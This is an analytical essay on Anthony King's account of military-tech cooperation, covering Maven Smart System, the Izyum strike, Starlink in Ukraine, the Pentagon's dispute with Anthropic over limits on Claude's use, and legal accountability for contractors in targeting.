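Summers is an awkward example of an alliance with technology firms. King calls him a well-known Silicon Valley entrepreneur, but FedScoop's *Army's 18th Airborne Corps hires former Exxon executive as CTO* reports that he came from the oil company ExxonMobil and had earlier worked in the Pentagon and elsewhere in the military. He joined the Corps on a contract designed to bring outside experts into government quickly. His work included moving the Corps to cloud computing, as part of a project that also sent soldiers to data courses and let them pitch their own apps. Hiring a specialist this way gives an army some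 independence from its suppliers. Palantir's contractors are stronger evidence for a military-tech complex, because they answered to a company with software to sell.

### The strike near Izyum

King's main example of the Corps' work is an attack on a Russian command post near Izyum, in eastern Ukraine. According to *Digital Targeting*, a Ukrainian strike hit the post on 1 May 2022 while General Valery Gerasimov, the head of Russia's armed forces, was visiting. It killed Major General Andrei Simonov and about 20 staff officers and wounded Gerasimov in the thigh. King thinks the Corps may have combined several data sources to find Gerasimov "with complete precision". He says that the process is classified and that he reconstructed it from public sources, mainly an article by Ignatius.

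American officials gave a very different account. Ukraine struck on the evening of 30 April, after Gerasimov had left for Russia, according to reports collected by The Moscow Times (2022). A senior Pentagon official confirmed the visit but could not confirm any injury, the South China Morning Post reported. Officials later told *The New York Times* that they had known about the visit in advance and had hidden it from the Ukrainians because they feared that killing Gerasimov could start a war between the United States and Russia. They said the Ukrainians found out anyway and Washington asked them not to attack, but the message arrived after they had launched the strike, according to Euromaidan Press' *US warned Ukraine against killing Russian top general Gerasimov*.

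King also suggests the weapon was probably HIMARS, an American rocket launcher. That cannot be right, because the United States did not promise Ukraine any HIMARS until about a month later. His use of Ignatius's article raises a similar problem, since the article came out in December 2022 and describes the targeting system as it worked by then. According to Jones, the practice of sending Ukraine coordinates with a priority level began in May 2022 with a test on one stationary target.

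The officials had good reason to play down their part, so their word does not settle the matter. Others in Washington said that same week that American intelligence had helped Ukraine target many of the roughly dozen Russian generals killed by then. The National Security Council called that report "irresponsible" and denied any intent to kill generals, according to The Vibes (2022). Both statements could be true. Jones writes that the White House forbade sharing the whereabouts of Russia's most senior leaders, but that the United States reportedly passed on the locations of mobile command posts, where other generals were likely to be. The Corps may therefore have helped Ukraine find the post near Izyum without telling it anything about Gerasimov, though there is no public evidence that it did.

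King nevertheless uses the strike again in his 2025 book as a main case for his idea of military-tech teaming. Task Force Dragon's work with HIMARS would have been a better case. Once the launchers reached Ukraine, the task force reviewed target lists, advised on where to put the launchers and suggested when to fire. This shows how closely the headquarters was involved in the fighting, but not how much Palantir's software or engineers contributed.

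### Military-tech teaming

Military-tech teaming is King's name for officers and civilian technologists working together inside a headquarters. He offers it in place of human-machine teaming, the idea that AI acts as a teammate of soldiers. King objects that a program has no purposes of its own and so cannot be a member of a team. He borrows Karl Marx's term "commodity fetishism" for the habit of treating something people have made as though its powers came from the thing itself. A display that seems to find targets by itself depends on people who collected and labelled the data, wrote the program and keep correcting it.

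This correction is useful because a commander who thinks of Maven as a clever colleague may not ask who last changed it or what data it lacks. But a headquarters needs both ideas, because they deal with different questions. Military-tech teaming is about who builds and maintains the software, while human-machine teaming, without the flattering word "teammate", is about which tasks an operator gives to the software and how far the operator should trust its answers. The operator still has to make those decisions when a good engineer is nearby.

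King's evidence about these headquarters comes largely from interviews with insiders. The interviews are a good source on who knew whom, why a general wanted a tool and how officers got on with engineers, which few documents record. They are much weaker evidence that the software worked, since many of the people King spoke to had a stake in it and secrecy keeps outsiders from checking. Kurilla's line about never going back reached King through an unnamed Air Force general. A press release would have been a more reliable source on the Corps' technology chief than the one King used. Manson's research has some of the same limits, since she spoke to Cukor every Friday for a year, but her sources also told her about the flickering markers and the analysts who gave up, and insiders are most believable when they admit such failures.

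### Maven in 2026

On 9 March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defence, ordered that Maven Smart System become a "program of record", an official programme with its own place in the Pentagon's budget. He wrote that this would provide the "stable funding and resourcing" needed to develop it and extend it across the forces (DefenseScoop, 2026). He gave officials until the end of September to complete the change. DefenseScoop reported in April that control would pass from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images and maps, to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, and that the contracts would move to an existing Army agreement with Palantir.

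The ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract was already above $1 billion in May 2025, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The Joint Staff, every American regional command, intelligence agencies and NATO allies use the system, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Maven began with three-month trials that a company could easily fail, but it now has the kind of secure budget that the Pentagon gives to aircraft and ships. This makes King's contrast with the military-industrial complex less clear, because Palantir now has much the same security as an established arms maker.

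The campaign against Iran has been Maven's largest test. Central Command said it hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every minute and a half, and the total had passed 12,000 by early April. It credited AI with cutting some tasks from hours or days to seconds, but did not name the tools. Manson told Hendrix that her own reporting had identified them as Maven Smart System with Anthropic's Claude. She also cautioned that the number of strikes need not be due to AI. Planners can prepare many targets long before a war, and many teams can work at once, so the average does not measure how long anyone spent checking a particular target.

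Maven, as used in Iran, is still formally a decision-support system. A person makes the final decision to strike, and the commander is responsible for it. But Manson found in 2023 and 2024 that Maven's developers counted six points in the decision process where a human took part, and that software was replacing the human at three of them. At one of the six, the human was becoming a supervisor. King is right that nobody has automated command, but his phrase "decision support" covers both an officer who studies several options and one who approves the only option on the screen, and Maven has been moving towards the second.

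The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute in New York, warns that operators who are supposed to verify AI-generated targets independently may become too willing to accept them, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Alnajar complains that King mentions it once in his book and never applies it to his own cases. The omission matters more for Iran than for the 2017 drone video. An analyst could look at the video and see whether a marked object was a truck. When software has combined satellite images, intercepted messages and older reports into a ranked list, an officer has to go back through all those sources to check one entry. Maven labels each piece of data, so this check is possible if there is time. Manson says outsiders could judge whether the vetting was adequate only if the military disclosed how long it took over each decision and how many sources it used to confirm each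 target.

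## What King thinks it means for power and accountability

King expects the military-tech complex to change who holds power in war and who answers for mistakes. Armies now depend on companies for services they need in combat. A company can limit or withdraw such a service, and it has owners and customers around the world to consider, so companies gain some control over a country's strategy. King also argues that civilian contractors now work inside the kill chain, which may weaken laws and norms written for soldiers. These claims need separate evidence, because a company may have clear duties or none, however powerful it is.

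### Starlink in Ukraine

King's example of private power is Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. Ukraine's digital minister publicly asked Elon Musk for it on 26 February 2022, two days after the Russian invasion began, and Musk switched it on within hours. Ukrainian units came to rely on it to communicate and control drones.

The best-known example of Musk's power over the war is his refusal, in September 2022, to activate Starlink coverage near Crimea for a Ukrainian sea-drone attack on the Russian fleet. Coverage there had never been on, though the Ukrainians had thought it was. Musk said that agreeing to their request would have made SpaceX complicit in "a major act of war", and later added that American sanctions on Crimea forbade the service without government approval. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography originally said that Musk had ordered engineers to turn coverage off, stranding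 the drones on their way to the attack. Isaacson corrected the account after Musk objected.

In July 2025, Reuters reported a different incident. Three people familiar with the order said Musk had cut existing coverage in parts of southern and eastern Ukraine in late September 2022, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. If Reuters is right, this is much better evidence for King than the Crimean story. Any supplier may decline to extend a service, but troops who have planned an attack around a working connection cannot easily replace it halfway through. Even the corrected Crimean story gives King some support, since a businessman decided whether a government at war could carry out an attack.

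The Pentagon gained some influence over Starlink in June 2023, when it began paying SpaceX to provide the service in Ukraine. Ukraine had few alternatives. Starlink's nearest rival, OneWeb, has roughly 650 satellites to Starlink's thousands, and the European Union does not expect its own network to be ready until about 2030.

### Thiel, Schmidt and the turn to defence

King connects this power to a political change among technology leaders. He describes Palantir as part of Peter Thiel's move from "global libertarianism to republican nationalism". After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Thiel wanted to bring a sceptical, left-leaning Silicon Valley into line with American security interests.

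Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, led an official body, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, with Robert Work. Its final report warned that the United States was behind in AI and suggested that intelligence might be the national security function best suited to AI. King uses the report as evidence of what defence policymakers want, but because Schmidt helped to write it, it is also evidence of the goals the technology industry wanted them to adopt. CNBC reported in 2022 that Schmidt had invested in AI companies while leading the commission.

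Shared politics better explains why such men seek military work than what they do once they have it. Musk sold rockets to the Pentagon but still refused the Ukrainian request. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, put Claude on classified networks but then refused to let the Pentagon use it for two purposes.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Amodei's refusal began the clearest test so far of whether a technology company can impose limits on the American military. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude for foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic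 gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that lawmakers did not anticipate what AI makes possible when they wrote existing surveillance law.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. As the court observed, the threats were hard to reconcile, because one treated the company as a danger to national security and the other treated it as essential to national security.

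Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to comply, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with the company. Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws.

The California court ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it and had denied the company a fair process. But the appeals court in Washington, ruling on the other law, backed the Pentagon by two votes to one on 25 September, which let the department go on removing Claude and barring its use in defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still open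 in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed similar rulings in the executive's favour since 2018.

The Pentagon switched to other AI models without waiting for the courts. Emil Michael, its technology chief, said in September that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved and that Maven had moved months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). By early October the department had stopped using Anthropic's tools, according to BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). Palantir's Shyam Sankar said the change had no operational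 impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

Both men had reasons to make the change sound easy. Michael had negotiated for the Pentagon, and Palantir sells the platform the models plug into, so it gains if customers believe one model is as good as another. An official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. But the official attributed this mainly to missing features in the Pentagon's unclassified system, so the comparison is weak evidence about the models that replaced Claude in Maven.

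### Who had the leverage

Anthropic could refuse to sign a contract, but it could do little else. According to the California court, the company could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude, and it could not alter or shut down a model already running on military systems. To change anything, it had to supply a new model, which the Pentagon would test before using. SpaceX has much more power over a customer in the middle of a battle, because it operates the Starlink network and can cut off a region immediately. Palantir's power is somewhere between theirs. An army could run Maven for a while without Palantir's engineers, but the software would fall behind as the enemy changed its habits.

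King's claim about power needs a distinction between companies that run a service and companies that give the customer a working copy. A company that has handed over a copy can still harm the customer by withholding the next version, but the customer has time to look for another supplier.

The Pentagon had more ways to apply pressure. It could cancel its own contracts, including an agreement worth up to $200 million, and frighten off other customers. Anthropic told the appeals court that it might lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. But Anthropic had more bargaining power when it had something its competitors lacked. The Pentagon still needed Claude in the short term, so it demanded up to six more months of service from a company it called a security risk. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally approved the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei about a new contract, saying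 "we are very close here". In April, senior White House officials were discussing cooperation on Mythos, a newer Anthropic model that the company was offering for cyber defence.

The US government threatened to compel Anthropic but never tried, so nobody knows how well compulsion would work. A court order can make a company deliver an existing model, but it is much harder to make unwilling researchers build a good new one. The Pentagon was able to replace Claude within months because several other American companies were ready to sell. Michael himself said that relying on a single model had been a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute. But the Pentagon did not replace Palantir, which may be harder to remove.

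Smaller countries have far less power over technology companies than the United States does. Ukraine could neither threaten SpaceX with American law nor build a substitute during the war. Private power over strategy is thus a greater problem for America's allies than for America, and Washington, as well as the company, may be able to withhold what they need.

There is also a good argument against letting companies set limits at all. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), published by the America First Policy Institute, argues that a company may decline the government's business, but a critical supplier creates uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses. Hegseth likewise objected to "unelected tech executives" deciding the fate of the armed forces. Anyone who thinks Musk should not have had the final say on an attack near Crimea ought to take this argument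 seriously when the executive is Amodei and the cause is more appealing.

The Pentagon's case was weaker on the facts. Michael said Anthropic had wanted officials to call it in real time for permission before crossing one of its limits. The California court found no evidence that the company sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. The majority in Washington thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks. At the hearing in May, one of those judges, Neomi Rao, called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The worry is fair, because testing cannot reveal everything a model might do, but it applies to every company's models, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect.

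Anthropic argued in its request for a rehearing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. If the ruling stands, companies will have less freedom to refuse. Congress could settle the dispute over the two uses by law, and voters could then hold its members responsible for the decision.

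### An engineer and the wrong building

King's claim about accountability rests on a short passage at the end of *Digital Targeting*, where he writes that civilian contractors are in effect "being integrated into the kill chain". He does not say which rule of war is at risk.

In a hypothetical case, a company's engineer works in a military headquarters, where officers complain that the targeting software overlooks enemy command posts in towns. The engineer lowers the score at which the software marks a building as suspicious. The software then ranks one building highly because it has counted a single mistaken report twice. An officer approves the strike, and a missile destroys the building, which is a block of flats.

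In 2009 the International Committee of the Red Cross published a test for when a civilian takes a direct part in hostilities. The civilian's act must meet three conditions:

1. It is likely to harm a side's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or things protected from attack.
2. It causes that harm directly, either by itself or as an integral part of a particular coordinated operation.
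3. Its purpose is to help one side in the conflict at the expense of the other.

The engineer's work probably meets the first and third conditions, since better targeting is meant to hurt the enemy. The test concerns likely harm, so it does not matter that the missile hit the wrong building. The second condition is harder to judge. If the engineer changed a general setting a week earlier, the work resembles designing or maintaining a weapon, which the Red Cross usually considers too remote. If the engineer worked beside the targeting officers, adjusting the software to find one headquarters for that evening's attack, the work was part of a particular operation and probably counts. Lawyers could disagree about many cases between these two, because the guidance is not binding and the Pentagon rejects parts of it.

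An engineer who takes a direct part in hostilities loses a civilian's protection from attack while doing so. The enemy could also prosecute a captured engineer, who would lack a soldier's immunity for lawful acts of war. But the test of direct participation does not determine who is to blame for the flats.

The commander has to do everything feasible to check that a target is military, and the legal test is based on the information reasonably available at the time. A commander who knew about the lower score and skipped an easy check would be in serious trouble, but one who hadn't been told would have a good defence. The engineer answers to an employer and, in some circumstances, to American military law, which can cover contractors who accompany forces in the field. But a careless change to a setting is unlikely to be a war crime, because war crimes normally require intent or something close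 to it.

The company answers to the Pentagon under its contract, but victims would find it hard to sue. In *Saleh v. Titan* (2009), the appeals court in Washington barred claims by Iraqi detainees against contractors whom the military had integrated into combat activities under its command. On that reasoning, a company is more protected from victims' lawsuits when its engineers work closely with officers. The protection has limits, however, and in 2024 an American jury ordered the contractor CACI to pay $42 million to three former Abu Ghraib prisoners. The state remains responsible under international law for what its forces did.

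King is right that there is a gap here, but it is mostly a gap in knowledge. The officer may not know that the engineer changed the score, and the engineer may never hear about the strike. A record of who made each change and when would help investigators more than a new legal category. The problem is also older than the military-tech complex. In 2015 the crew of an American gunship mistook a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for another building and destroyed it, killing 42 people. The military disciplined 16 personnel but charged nobody with a crime.

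Claude's role in Maven raises a problem that King's account of engineers in headquarters does not cover. Anthropic could not see the military's questions to Claude, so if a strike had gone wrong, the company could not have said what Claude was asked or how it answered. Only the Pentagon and its contractors could have reconstructed the exchange.

### Bad data and 7 October

The invented strike began with a mistaken report, the kind of bad data King warns about. His main example of failure is the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, which surprised Israel two years after its campaign in Gaza had been called "the first digital war".

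Missing data was only part of the problem. *The New York Times* reported in November 2023 that Israeli intelligence had obtained a detailed Hamas plan for such an attack more than a year before, and that officers had judged it beyond Hamas's abilities. This supports King's view that war requires judgement as well as data. It gives less support to his conclusion that humans remain essential to using AI well, since the officers had the crucial document and misjudged it.

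Israel's head of military intelligence and its chief of staff later resigned, and both accepted responsibility. When a failure is too large to hide, commanders can thus still be held accountable even in a military that relies heavily on technology, but a mistaken strike on one building among thousands of targets attracts much less attention.

### The critics and King's likely reply

Jacobin describes King's book as "light on both jargon and normative positions", which may be partly a compliment. It takes a much harsher position than King, arguing that corporate software is turning combat judgement into a commodity while armies keep just enough procedural human control to deflect responsibility. In the invented case, the officer's approval would make the strike look like a human decision even if the officer had no way to question the ranking.

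The anthropologist Lucy Suchman made a related argument about Project Maven in *Algorithmic warfare and the reinvention of accuracy* (2020). She separates two meanings of accuracy, hitting the chosen target and choosing the right one. Better software and missiles can improve the first while the second remains doubtful. Suchman expects automated analysis to make matters worse, because it speeds up targeting that already relies on profiling and lacks accountability for its errors. The missile that destroyed the flats was perfectly accurate in the first sense. King blurs the two meanings when he refers to the "complete precision" with which data may have located Gerasimov.

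*Digital Targeting* came out before Jacobin's review and does not answer these critics, but King's texts suggest a reply. He would probably say that scholars cannot assign responsibility until they know who does the work, and that his research identifies people left out of the debate about killer robots. He might add that treating the machine as the culprit lets those people escape blame. That would be a reasonable defence of his method, but it would not fully meet Jacobin's objection, because King tends to describe the use of AI as a collective human choice, and a court or an inquiry has to decide what each person did wrong.

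### Oversight in Britain

Britain has tried to assign responsibility for military AI to particular people. Ministry of Defence rules published in November 2024, known as JSP 936, require the main parts of the ministry to appoint senior officers responsible for AI, and require project teams to assess ethical risks throughout a system's life. A year earlier, a House of Lords committee had argued that Parliament needs timely information to hold ministers to account. But the committee concentrated on autonomous weapons, a preoccupation that King criticises in scholars.

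Officials inside the ministry carry out most of these checks, and a company has matching duties only if its contract imposes them. At the end of 2025 the ministry gave Palantir a contract worth about £240 million without a competition. A British officer who had to explain a strike on the wrong building would need that contract to provide access to the company's record of changes and to the engineer who made them.
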